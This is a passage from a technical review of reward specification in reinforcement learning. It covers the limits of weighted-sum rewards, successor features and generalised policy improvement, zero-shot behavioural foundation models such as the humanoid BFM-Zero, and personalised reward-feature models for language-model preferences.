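Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group with its own utility function, whose members each have one too. He showed that if any two lotteries with the same expected utility for every member also have the same expected utility for the group, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Replacing people with outcome features and lotteries with policies gives nearly the same result for reinforcement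 learning. Skalse and Abate needed a separate proof because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every possible lottery over them, whereas a decision process may have infinitely many trajectories and its policies produce only some of the possible lotteries over them.

The theorem implies that, except in special cases, no Markov reward can rank policies by their worst outcome, by strict priorities, by how many targets they meet, or by one outcome subject to a minimum level of another. In one such case, the same outcome is always the lowest, so ranking policies by their worst outcome involves only that outcome.

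These results concern the ranking of all policies. There is always a reward that makes one chosen policy optimal, as long as that policy doesn't randomise and depends only on the current state. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) use a reward of +1 when the agent does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. Skalse and Abate justify the stricter standard of ranking all policies because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so a reward also has to rank the flawed ones correctly.

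#### Strict priorities

Strict priorities illustrate the gap between the two standards. Suppose the rocket's operator wants to minimize lethal accelerations first, then uncomfortable ones, then turns, and will never trade a higher priority for a lower one. The gentle flight is best under this rule, and modest weights are enough to select it.

No set of weights reproduces the whole ranking. Under Armstrong's weights, a one-in-a-million chance of a lethal acceleration carries the same penalty as a thousandth of a turn. An operator with a strict priority would refuse that risk even to save a million turns. A large finite weight better describes an operator who would accept it, because that operator doesn't have a strict priority.

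#### Limits

Suppose the operator wants the fastest flight with no lethal accelerations and at most two uncomfortable ones. If the limit applies to every flight, the answer is the eleven-turn flight with two uncomfortable accelerations, which no weights make optimal. If the limit applies on average, the rocket can finish sooner on average by taking the ten-turn flight, which has three uncomfortable accelerations, two times out of three and the gentle flight the rest of the time. This mixture averages two uncomfortable accelerations and 10⅔ turns. It is optimal under weights that count an uncomfortable acceleration as exactly 2/3 of a turn, but so is each of the two flights alone, so maximizing the weighted sum doesn't ensure that the rocket stays within the limit.

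Bowling and colleagues argue that limits on averages conflict with an axiom of rational choice called independence. If someone prefers A to B, then that person should also prefer "A on heads, C on tails" to "B on heads, C on tails", since C is the same in both. In their example, an agent makes two moves, each left or right, and collects two rewards:

| Moves | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
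| Left, left | 1 | −1 |
| Left, right | 0 | −1 |
| Right, left | 1 | −1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximize the average main reward while keeping the average second reward at or above zero. Plan A is a coin toss between right-left and right-right, which averages (0.5, 0). Plan B is left-left, which gives (1, −1). Plan A is better because B's second reward is below zero. If each plan is mixed half and half with right-right, A averages (0.25, 0.5) and B averages (0.5, 0). Both mixtures meet the limit and B's has the higher main reward, so the preference reverses.

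Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the goals in cases like this are reasonable but break the axioms, or are unreasonable. The answer may depend on the kind of limit. A factory with a yearly emissions quota can stay within it despite a high-emission day if earlier days were clean, so the reversal makes sense. A finite penalty for each run that breaks a limit never causes a reversal, because the penalty is part of that run's utility.

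### Adding up over time

A weighted sum also requires each outcome to add up step by step, as trip duration does because every step adds 1. Peak acceleration, one of the measures that Shi and Knox suggest, doesn't add up this way. The gentle flight has a peak of 1 and the hard flight a peak of 2, however many accelerations each contains.

A designer can fix this by adding the highest acceleration so far to the state. The feature is the amount by which each new acceleration exceeds that maximum, or zero if it doesn't. Accelerations of 1, 2, 1 and 3 give feature values of 1, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to the peak of 3. This is the general construction from Bowling and colleagues, except that the state stores one number instead of the whole run. The maximum can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the rocket's 10,000 states become at most 40,000. The method works in this form only without discounting, since a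 discount would make a late peak count for less than an early one.

Switching features changes which flight is best. Suppose the only penalty for acceleration is now on its peak, with each unit penalized as much as 2.5 turns. The gentle flight then scores −14.5 and the hard flight −14. The milder nine-turn flight also scores −14, because uncomfortable accelerations after the first add no penalty. The designer therefore has to find out whether passengers mind the worst jolt or the number of jolts, and tuning the weight on either feature won't settle this.

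#### What the axioms require

Several theorems give the exact conditions under which a person's preferences can be expressed as a sum over time. They build on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average of some utility. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and the preferences must not form cycles. They must also satisfy independence and continuity. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Applied to whole runs, the result gives each run a utility but does not assign utilities to its individual steps.

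Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom called memorylessness, under which the past never changes how a person compares possible futures. It might seem to guarantee a plain sum of rewards, but they prove that it gives

utility(step, then the rest) = reward(step) + multiplier(step) × utility(the rest)

An injury early in a trip could multiply the enjoyment of everything afterwards by one half without changing which continuation is best. A plain sum needs a multiplier of 1 at every step, which requires a stronger axiom, additivity. Additivity implies that people can improve one part of a run while ignoring the parts that are already fixed.

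Comparing two coin tosses shows why additivity removes the multiplier. The first toss gives a step and its continuation on heads and nothing on tails. The second gives the step alone on heads and the continuation alone on tails. Under the axiom, a person is indifferent between them. The first toss has half the utility of the step followed by the continuation, and the second has half the sum of their separate utilities. Unless the continuation is worth nothing, these are equal only if the multiplier is 1.

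Bowling and colleagues use a more general axiom, in which the multiplier is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. This axiom and the four earlier ones all hold exactly when a Markov reward with such a discount represents the preferences. None of these results implies that the reward depends on only a few features, so anyone who wants a short weighted sum has to assume that separately.

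Preferences about peak acceleration violate memorylessness. After one severe jolt, a second equally severe one makes the outcome no worse, so the past affects how possible futures compare. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest including more of the past in the state in such cases. Adding the running maximum of acceleration does this.

#### Tasks that need a memory

Some simple instructions also cannot be expressed by a reward without memory. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward on the grid position makes these four better than all the others.

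A smaller example shows why. Suppose an agent visits two states in turn, and the task is to take a different action in each. If taking the first action in one state and the second in the other is optimal, and so is the reverse, then both actions are optimal in each state. Taking the same action in both states is therefore optimal too, although the task forbids it. The grid task can be expressed by remembering the previous move and counting changes of direction.

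Abel and colleagues define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they find tasks that no Markov reward captures, assuming finitely many states and actions, policies that don't randomise, and a fixed discount. They also give an efficient test that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the test compares their visit frequencies with those of policies that differ from them in a single action, and looks for a reward that separates the two groups. They applied the test to random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express, and these became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

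A designer who wants to use one reward in several environments cannot rely on testing each environment separately. Abel and colleagues prove that each environment can have a reward that expresses the task even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

#### Risk and diminishing value

Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this with a utility function that rises more and more slowly. The same kind of function describes diminishing value, where the tenth delivery matters less than the first.

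Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount is at least 0.5, replacing one Markov reward with another can't add risk aversion if both rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions the same way. The returns of one are then a rescaled and shifted version of the returns of the other, which leaves attitudes to risk unchanged.

The theorem covers even sequences that the dynamics make impossible, and it has exceptions if we exclude those. In a tree-shaped environment, there is only one way to reach each state, so the state identifies the whole path to it and a new reward can transform the returns in any way. Skalse and Abate consider this of little use, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would fail elsewhere. When there is no discounting, keeping a running total gives much of the same benefit without any knowledge of the dynamics. For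 example, if n deliveries are worth √n, the first adds 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32, so the agent only has to count deliveries.

When outcomes are added up over time, the best action may depend on earlier random results. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Choosing 1 gives the highest average total, 1.5. But if the objective subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the agent does better by choosing the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can't do this unless the state records the first result.

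### Changing the features or changing the utility

One response to all these limits is to keep the weighted sum and change the features. The planner could measure total service and service to the worse-served village each day. The single-village routes then have outcomes of (1, 0) and the slow route has (0.8, 0.4), so the slow route scores higher whenever the second weight is more than half the first. The reward is still short, and its second weight sets how much total service the planner will give up for fairness. Features can also represent thresholds, diminishing value and importance that varies with context.

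This risks leading back to the trivial case. If the planner's only feature were the geometric mean of the two services, its weight would give no information about the trade-off, because the feature would already define it. Some useful features are also hard to compute. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise all the others, but the list depends on the dynamics, so no single reward covers every environment.

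The alternative is to keep the outcomes as a vector and apply a nonlinear utility to their totals. Vamplew and colleagues argue that this makes rewards easier to design, because the environment's rewards only have to record what happened and the utility can express what people want. Their example is a mining company that might breach its supply contracts by gambling on exploration. The utility is

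u = d × (amount mined) − (p + h) × (1 if the company breaches its contracts, otherwise 0)

where d is the price per unit, p is the contractual penalty and h is the cost of the damage to the company's reputation. Nobody knows h, so they propose learning a policy for each of several values and letting the managers choose between the results.

This utility is nonlinear in the amount mined, but it is a weighted sum of two features, the amount mined and whether the company breached its contracts. An agent whose state includes the amount mined so far could use the linear form, and the managers could still choose between policies by varying the weight on breaches. For utilities that score each run separately, the two approaches differ mainly in where the designer puts the nonlinearity.

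The computational difficulties are similar too. Standard algorithms split a run's value into the immediate reward and the value of what follows, but this split is not valid under a nonlinear utility. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a utility that multiplies two totals. If the agent considers only future rewards, (1, 1) is better than (10, 0), since the products are 1 and 0. But if it has already collected (0, 10), the final totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the second option is much better.

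Their algorithm therefore bases its decisions on the rewards collected so far and the time remaining, as well as the current state. It rounds the collected rewards to a grid to limit the number of cases. They prove that the result is close to optimal for smooth utilities, and that the running time does not grow exponentially with the number of states if the number of outcomes is fixed. Vamplew and colleagues warn that even reward shaping that is harmless in an ordinary reward may change the best policy if it passes through a nonlinear utility, so it may have to remain a separate objective.

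The two approaches differ in substance when the utility applies to averages. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting a certain trajectory to happen at least half the time, but not caring about raising its probability further. No score for individual runs can express this, because any score that rewards the trajectory also rewards making it more likely. The yearly emissions quota and the planner's aim of equal average service are goals of this kind, and adding features to individual runs won't make either goal expressible as such a score.

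Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, considering only policies that depend on the current state. They find that none is both among the most expressive and straightforward to optimise with current methods. Reward machines, for example, add a small finite memory to an ordinary reward. This is enough to track the rocket's peak acceleration, but reward machines can't express some objectives that other methods can. Applying an arbitrary function to a vector of average outcomes is far more expressive, but using its full power requires a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which would mean 700 million rewards for the rocket.

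## Experiments on reusing outcome features for new tasks, environments and people

A weighted sum rules out some preferences, but it lets a designer reuse parts of the problem when something changes. If people's preferences change, the agent needs new weights, but its predictions of what each known policy does are still correct. If the environment changes, the designer may want the same things, but what the agent learned about getting them is out of date. A new person has new preferences and may also care about outcomes that nobody has measured yet.

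| What changes | Outcome features φ | Weights w | Stored outcome forecasts ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Keep | Replace | Keep |
| Dynamics | Keep, if the agent can still measure them | Keep | Recompute |
| Person | Keep, if they cover what the person cares about | Fit to the person's comparisons | Keep |

### New weights in the same environment

The formula J = w·μ(π) ranks the policies that an agent already has. To build a better policy out of them, the agent needs forecasts from every situation it might be in, not only from the start. These forecasts are the successor features. For a policy π, ψ(s, a; π) is the expected outcome vector when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

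ψ(s, a; π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

Separating the first step from the rest gives a Bellman equation, which links the forecast in one state to the forecast in the next:

ψ(s, a; π) = φ(s, a) + γ E[ ψ(s′, π(s′); π) ]

For instance, the first turn of the rocket's hard flight contributes one turn and one uncomfortable acceleration, and the rest contributes eight turns and seven uncomfortable accelerations, so ψ at the start is (1, 1) + (8, 7) = (9, 8). Ordinary values satisfy the same equation with the reward in place of φ, so any algorithm that learns values can also learn ψ. Multiplying ψ by the weights gives Q(s, a; π) = w·ψ(s, a; π), the value of taking action a in state s and then following π.

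Barreto and colleagues use these forecasts in a procedure called generalised policy improvement. When new weights arrive, the agent scores every available action under every stored policy. It gives each action the best of its scores, and takes the action that comes out highest:

π(s) = the action a with the largest maxᵢ w·ψ(s, a; πᵢ)

It does this again in the next state, so it can switch from one stored policy to another partway through a run.

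Suppose that the rocket has stored only the gentle and hard flights, and that an uncomfortable acceleration now counts as much as 0.35 of a turn. To keep the example small, assume that a stored policy can dock only from the positions and velocities on its own route. The rocket then has a real choice at three points on its way. The start and square 6 (counting from the start) lie on both routes. Square 26 at velocity 4 lies only on the gentle route, but if the rocket keeps that velocity for one turn, it reaches square 30 at velocity 4. This is a point on the hard route, with two turns and two uncomfortable accelerations left. The pairs in this table are the turns and uncomfortable accelerations still to come:

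| Where the rocket is | Follow the gentle route | Follow the hard route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Accelerate +1: (12, 0), score −12 | Accelerate +2: (9, 8), score −11.8 | +2 |
| Square 6, velocity 4 | Accelerate +1: (8, 0), score −8 | Accelerate +2: (6, 6), score −8.1 | +1 |
| Square 26, velocity 4 | Accelerate −1: (4, 0), score −4 | Accelerate 0 to join it: (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2), score −3.7 | 0 |

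The rocket starts on the hard route, switches to the gentle one at square 6, and returns to the hard one at square 30 for the final approach. Its accelerations are +2, +2, 0, +1, +1, −1, −1, 0, −2 and −2, which cover the 36 squares. The flight takes ten turns with four uncomfortable accelerations and scores −11.4, better than both stored flights. The milder nine-turn flight from the earlier threshold table scores higher still, at −10.75, but switching between the hard and gentle routes can't produce it.

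#### What the theory guarantees

With exact forecasts, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. Suppose an agent uses the rule for one step and then follows whichever stored policy has the best forecast. It does at least as well as the best stored policy, because the rule picks the action with the highest forecast. By the same argument, using the rule for each further step never lowers the value. If the forecasts of value are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ is 0.9.

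A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one. Suppose each stored policy is optimal for some weight vector wⱼ. Then for new weights w,

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where φₘₐₓ is the length of the longest feature vector. An agent should therefore do well on a task if it has solved a similar one, with similarity measured by the distance between the weights. The bound is loose, though. If feature vectors and weights have length at most 1 and γ is 0.9, every return lies between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20. With exact forecasts, the bound is 2 when the nearest stored weights are 0.1 away, and it reaches 20 at a distance of 1, where it no longer rules anything out.

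#### Early experiments

In their first experiment, Barreto and colleagues put an agent in a two-dimensional space of four rooms containing three classes of objects. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way. Every 20,000 steps the rewards for the three classes changed to new random values between −1 and 1, for 250 tasks in total. The agent with successor features received more than twice the average return of an agent that reused its old policies by an earlier method. That agent received about twice as much as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that doesn't reuse policies.

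Some versions of the agent learned their features from the first 20 tasks. They improved faster than the version with exact features, perhaps because the learned features were active nearly everywhere and gave the agent more frequent feedback.

The second experiment used a simulated two-joint arm and 12 target positions. The agent trained on four targets, and its performance on the other eight also improved. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the agent had been predicting its distance to the test targets throughout training. It only had to handle new weights on outcomes it already measured, which is easier than handling an outcome it has never seen.

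Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, moved the object-collecting task to a 3D room, which the agent saw only through first-person images of 84 by 84 pixels. The room held televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and each task set a reward for each of these four types. The researchers used the rewards of the training tasks as features instead of designing features by hand. This works because each training reward is a weighted sum of outcomes, so a weighted sum of training rewards is also a weighted sum of those outcomes.

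One experiment tested the agent on nine unfamiliar combinations of rewards. Using only its stored policies, the agent did well almost immediately, because it only had to learn a few weights. Agents that learned by ordinary means needed many millions of steps, though they eventually matched or overtook it on some tasks. A version that also trained a new policy for the current task did best on nearly all the tasks. The new policy helped most when the task had negative rewards, because the stored policies had all been learned on tasks that only rewarded picking things up.

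The stored policies therefore matter as much as the features. If every training task had penalised objects instead, the tasks would span the same set of rewards, but standing still would be the best policy in all of them. The agent would then store several copies of the same policy and have little to combine. Barreto and colleagues left open how to choose a set of policies that works well across all tasks.

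They also extended the guarantee to rewards that the features can't express. The loss bound then has an additional term, 2/(1 − γ) times the largest one-step gap between the true reward and the weighted sum approximating it. To check this, they trained the agent on tasks that always gave the third and fourth object types the same reward, then tested it on tasks that gave them different rewards. Its performance fell in some cases, but generally not by much.

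### Choosing which policies to store

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, present an algorithm that looks for a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every weight vector. It starts with the weight vectors that put all the weight on a single outcome. Then it works out how the best score among the stored policies varies with the weights. With two outcomes, the graph of this score consists of straight segments, with a kink wherever two stored policies tie for best. A 1988 theorem by Cheng shows that the largest possible improvement is always at one of these kinks, so the algorithm only has to check there. It finds the best policy at a kink, stores it if it is new, recomputes the kinks, and repeats until no improvement is possible at any of them.

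For the rocket's non-lethal flights, the algorithm takes five rounds. If only turns matter, the best flight takes nine turns with five uncomfortable accelerations (breaking ties in favour of comfort). If only comfort matters, the best is the gentle flight. These two tie when an uncomfortable acceleration is as bad as 0.6 of a turn. At that weight, the ten-turn flight scores −11.8 and the other two score −12, so the algorithm stores the ten-turn flight. This creates new kinks at 1/2 and 2/3 of a turn, which are the thresholds in the earlier table. No flight scores better than the stored ones at either kink, so the algorithm stops with three policies.

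An agent often needs fewer policies than the full set, because generalised policy improvement can produce some of the missing ones by combining those it has. In *Deep Sea Treasure*, a standard test problem on a 10-by-11 grid, a submarine must balance the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. After the algorithm had learned three policies, combining them reproduced every policy in the full set. On a simulated arm, the algorithm solved the problem in five rounds, and rival methods had not matched it after another 15. In the four-room environment, a rival method that always trains on the weights for which its current policies do worst was ahead for the first five rounds, but then stopped improving.

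Alegre and colleagues consider only weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. This excludes some rewards, because rescaling can't make a negative weight positive, although they describe it as no loss of generality on the grounds that rescaling a reward doesn't change the best policy. The method therefore covers every trade-off between outcomes when the designer already knows whether more or less of each is better, such as more treasure and less time. If some users want to collect hats and others want to avoid them, the designer has to include both "hats collected" and "hats avoided" as features. The full set of policies can also be very large when there are many features.

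### Learned features and zero-shot methods

Newer methods learn features from experience that contains no rewards, instead of using a designer's list of outcomes. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the goal, called zero-shot reinforcement learning, as performing optimally on any reward function a user supplies later, without further training or planning. Researchers call such an agent a behavioural foundation model. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several of these methods share the successor-feature framework and differ in how they choose the features φ.

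The best-known alternative to hand-picked features is the forward-backward representation, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021. It rests on an approximate factorisation of the future. Let M(s′ | s, a, z) be the discounted number of times that the agent will visit state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy number z. Training looks for two functions, F and B, such that

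M(s′ | s, a, z) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. The value of an action is the sum of these visits times the reward in each state, so for any reward r

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·E[ r(s′) B(s′) ]

The average on the right is a short list of numbers that depends on the reward but not on the agent's current state. The training is designed so that this list also serves as the policy number z. To give the agent a new task, a user writes a reward formula, and a program evaluates it on a sample of stored states, averages r(s′)B(s′) over the sample, and passes the result to the policy. The vector z corresponds to the weights and F to ψ.

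The survey describes a 2023 comparison by Touati and colleagues in which forward-backward representations did better than methods based on successor features across a wider range of settings. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains features to predict the agent's next state, with a penalty that stops the features from becoming copies of each other. These features were competitive with those from much more complicated methods, so forward-backward representations may not keep their lead, and researchers still don't agree on how to learn the features.

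#### A test on a real robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) built what they call the first behavioural foundation model for real humanoid robots. They trained it in simulation on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 controllable joints, using about 40 recordings of human motion to keep its movements natural. They then gave the physical robot rewards for walking at a given velocity, raising its wrists, and sitting or crouching. The robot performed these tasks without retraining. It could also combine tasks when given a weighted sum of their rewards, such as walking backwards with its arms raised, which is the kind of reuse that the linear form is meant to allow.

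The tests on the physical robot were qualitative, so the numbers come from simulation. Li and colleagues compared their model with an idealised version that had complete information about the robot's state and unchanging physics. Their model was 2.5% worse at tracking motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse at maximising rewards. They attribute part of the gap in reward maximisation to the test rewards being sparse, which meant that small mistakes greatly reduced the score. They also suspect the step that turns a reward into z. This step uses a random sample of states, and for one reward, a few samples produced very poor behaviour.

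The vector z specifies only part of the robot's objective. During training, the policy maximised F·z plus two other terms, one that rewarded moving like a human and one that penalised unsafe or physically awkward states. These terms are sensible, but they don't appear in the rewards a user writes, and the user can't remove them by changing those rewards.

#### What a short list of features leaves out

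No short list of features can serve every possible reward. In *SUAF*, Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum loss from using one. They consider how much better or worse each action is than what a fixed reference policy usually does. Part of this difference is the immediate reward, which the agent can compute exactly. The delayed part is a sum over pairs of features, each with a strength σᵢ that measures how much the current action affects the aspect of the future that the pair represents.

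For a process with finitely many states, the complete list has fewer pairs than there are states, which for the rocket still allows up to 9,999. If the agent keeps only the k strongest pairs, the worst mean squared error over all rewards of size 1 is

(γ/(1 − γ))² × σₖ₊₁²

Tang and colleagues prove that no other k features chosen before the reward is known can do better. When γ is 0.99, the first factor is 9,801, so even a weak discarded feature can matter a lot to a far-sighted agent. The top k features are also best on average, but only if rewards are equally likely to point in any direction. People's goals are not spread evenly, and someone may care intensely about a rare event that the agent's actions seldom affect. A designer who knows what people care about can include that event as a feature regardless of its strength.

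### New dynamics

Zero-shot methods normally assume that only the reward changes. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent for one fixed Markov decision process. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that the standard setting also lets the agent see the full state. Both assumptions tend to fail when an agent moves from a simulator to the real world.

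When the dynamics change, the features and weights can still be right while the stored forecasts are wrong. Suppose that heavier cargo limits the rocket's engine to accelerations of 1. The passengers feel the same about delay and discomfort, so the features and weights don't need to change. If an uncomfortable acceleration counts as much as 0.35 of a turn, the best flight is now the gentle one, because every faster flight needs accelerations that the engine can't produce. But the stored forecasts still put the hard flight at (9, 8), which scores −11.8, against −12 for the gentle flight. Generalised policy improvement would therefore start on a route that the rocket can no longer fly.

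Reusing a specification is therefore different from reusing a learned solution. The rocket's designer can copy "each uncomfortable acceleration counts as 0.35 of a turn" to the new rocket, but then has to plan or train again, because the specification defines only the goal and not how to reach it. Reusing the forecasts saves that work, but only while the dynamics they describe still hold.

The same applies when an agent stays in the same environment but gets a new world model, which predicts what follows each action. A feature such as "number of collisions" carries over if the agent can still recognise a collision in the new model's predictions. If it can't, because the new model represents the world differently, someone has to redefine the measurement, but its weight can stay the same. Learned features are harder to carry over. The function B in a forward-backward representation is learned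 from one set of dynamics, and a different world may need different features. The user can keep the original reward formula but may not be able to reuse the vector z calculated from it.

A copied weight can also fail in a new environment if the designer chose it because it made the agent behave well in one simulator. The weight may have been correcting for a quirk of that simulator.

#### Forecasts also depend on the policy

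Even in a fixed environment, ψ describes only one policy. Accelerating by 2 at the start leads to (9, 8) if the rocket then completes the hard flight, but to (11, 2) if it switches to the gentle route after six squares and stays on it. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) illustrates this with two small processes that have the same dynamics but different rewards. The best action in the second state differs between them, which changes the successor features of the first state.

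Their experiments used a 10-by-10 grid in which the goal moved from time to time. They did not vary the dynamics, so the results concern only ψ's dependence on the policy. When the goal moved by a single cell, keeping the old ψ sped up learning. When the goal rotated through the four corners, the agent with successor features took 34.5 steps per episode on average, against 99.5 for a comparable agent without them. But the agent with successor features went back to nearly random exploration each time the goal moved. A version that explored at a constant rate of 30% learned the first goal, then reached the 200-step limit when the goal moved. It did well again only when a goal similar to the first came back.

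Lehnert and colleagues go too far in concluding that successor features are unsuitable for transfer between tasks with different optimal policies. Their agent kept a single ψ and adjusted it after each change, whereas Barreto and colleagues store a separate ψ for each policy and choose among them. Lehnert's grid experiments are a good argument against relying on one ψ, but they don't test a larger collection.

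#### Treating dynamics as a weighted sum too

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, try to transfer forecasts across dynamics as well as rewards. They write the probability of each next state as a weighted sum, with a second weight vector p that describes the environment. The agent learns a table of forecasts τ, one row for each component of the dynamics and one column for each outcome feature, and computes

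Q = p·τ·w

A new environment then means a new p, just as new preferences mean a new w. The formula is exact if the forecasts come from the same dynamics. Otherwise it is right only for the first step, because the forecasts for later steps still follow the old dynamics. Nikulski and colleagues add terms for this error to Barreto and colleagues' loss bound. These terms grow with the distance between the old and new p, and disappear when the two match.

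On a grid with unfamiliar combinations of rewards and dynamics, their method had 93.6% policy accuracy, compared with 86.7% for an earlier successor-feature method. Varying only the rewards during training gave 86.8%, and varying only the dynamics gave 91.3%, so most of the improvement came from varying the dynamics.

The method makes a strong assumption. If the components are complete sets of dynamics, an equal mixture of a strong engine and a weak one produces a rocket that has one or the other at random each turn, not an engine of medium strength. To represent a medium engine, the agent needs a component for it.

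Li and colleagues randomly varied their humanoid's mass, friction and other physical properties during training, and they gave the policy its recent history so that it could adjust. Moving the model to a different simulator then changed its performance by less than 7%. But with an extra 4 kg fixed to its torso, the real robot lost its balance while standing on one leg and hit something within five seconds. The researchers then searched for a better z, without changing the network, and the robot stood for more than 15 seconds.

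The search worked, but it changed what z means. The original z specified a pose. The new z is whatever input makes a network trained on a lighter robot hold that pose under the extra load, so it also includes a correction for the dynamics. Someone who read it as a statement of preferences would misunderstand what the operators wanted.

### New people

Language-model developers usually train one reward model on many people's comparisons of responses and reuse it for everyone. If 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer another, a model that always picks the majority's answer gives the rest an answer they like less.

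Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each person a separate weight vector. Their reward-feature model scores a response y to a prompt x for person h as

rₕ(x, y) = wₕ·φ(x, y)

A language model computes the features φ, which all raters share. Each comparison in the training data is labelled with an anonymous rater number, and raters don't have to explain their choices. Training adjusts φ and all the raters' weights together so that the Bradley-Terry model predicts those choices. For a new person, the program keeps φ fixed and fits only that person's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, so every local optimum is global, and it works with little data.

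#### Why many raters help more than many answers

Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can be from its error on the whole population. With m raters who each make n comparisons, and when m is large, the gap is at most about

√( 2 ln(2/δ) × (W/n + B) / m )

with probability 1 − δ. W measures how much the error varies from one answer to another for the same person, and B measures how much the average error varies between people. More answers per rater reduce only the W term. If m stays fixed, the B term remains however many questions each rater answers. The bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a freshly sampled rater, though a real project may find it impractical to recruit so many people. The formula covers a single model chosen in advance, and the version for a model fitted to the data has an extra term for the model's complexity.

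#### The experiments

The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and responses with 60,829 training examples and 985 test examples. The reward model was a version of Gemma, a small language model with two billion parameters. Barreto and colleagues wrote 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, and defined each artificial rater by whether it liked or disliked each feature, which gives 8,192 possible raters. The model received only the raters' choices and had to learn its own features.

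They tested the model on 500 raters who had contributed nothing to the training. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons from each new rater, it predicted about 70% of the rater's other choices. They compared it with these alternatives:

| Method | Result with ten comparisons per new rater |
|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | About 70% correct |
| One shared reward model, no adaptation | Lower than the reward-feature model |
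| Shared model with its last layer refitted to each rater | About the same as no adaptation |
| Nonlinear personal models | Poor, probably because they had too many parameters to fit |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o with the ten examples in the prompt | About chance |

Refitting the last layer of a shared model also produces a weighted sum for each person, but it seems to fail because a model trained on everyone's pooled choices loses the features on which people differ. Changing the weights can't recover those features. The result for Gemini and GPT-4o is less useful now, since both date from 2024 and current models are far stronger.

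The model adapted well after thirty comparisons, and more helped only slightly. Barreto and colleagues also had the adapted model choose the best of up to 40 responses to each prompt. New raters preferred its choices to those of the shared model, and its advantage grew with the number of responses.

These tests favour the linear form because every artificial rater's preferences were exactly a weighted sum, the raters never made mistakes, and no rater cared ten times as much about one feature as about another. The experiments show that the method can recover weighted-sum preferences from very few answers, but they don't test whether people have such preferences.

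A second set of experiments approximated real opinions more closely by using published reward models in place of people. Eight of these models ranked responses from UltraFeedback, and ten ranked those from another collection, PersonalLLM. In each round, the researchers trained on all but one model and adapted to the one left out with 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or clearly beat the alternatives in most cases. However, each published model averages over many people, and the researchers removed examples on which nearly all the models agreed. Barreto and colleagues expect a bigger advantage with real individuals but did not test any.

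Another comparison was an attempt to reproduce the test of an existing method, variational preference learning, which represents each user by a learned code instead of weights on shared features. The raters in this test had other answers in the training data. The reward-feature model predicted 61.6% of their choices and the earlier method 61.5%. Shenfeld and colleagues and Bose and colleagues independently proposed the reward-feature model's architecture at about the same time.

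#### What the personal weights mean

Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each learned feature as a criterion that people use, and each weight as how much a person values it. They argue that the linear form should make the model easier to interpret, but their experiments measure prediction and don't test this claim.

There is a mathematical reason for caution. Take any invertible matrix A, replace the features φ with Aφ, and adjust the weights to match:

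w·φ = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Aφ)

Two versions of the features and weights can give identical rewards, so we can't distinguish them using any set of comparisons. For example, one version might have the features "length" and "politeness", with weights of (1, 0) for a user who cares only about length. Another might have the features "length plus politeness" and "length minus politeness". The same user's weights are then (½, ½), which seems to mean something quite different. Training procedures may favour one version in practice, but nothing makes them favour the one whose features have names.

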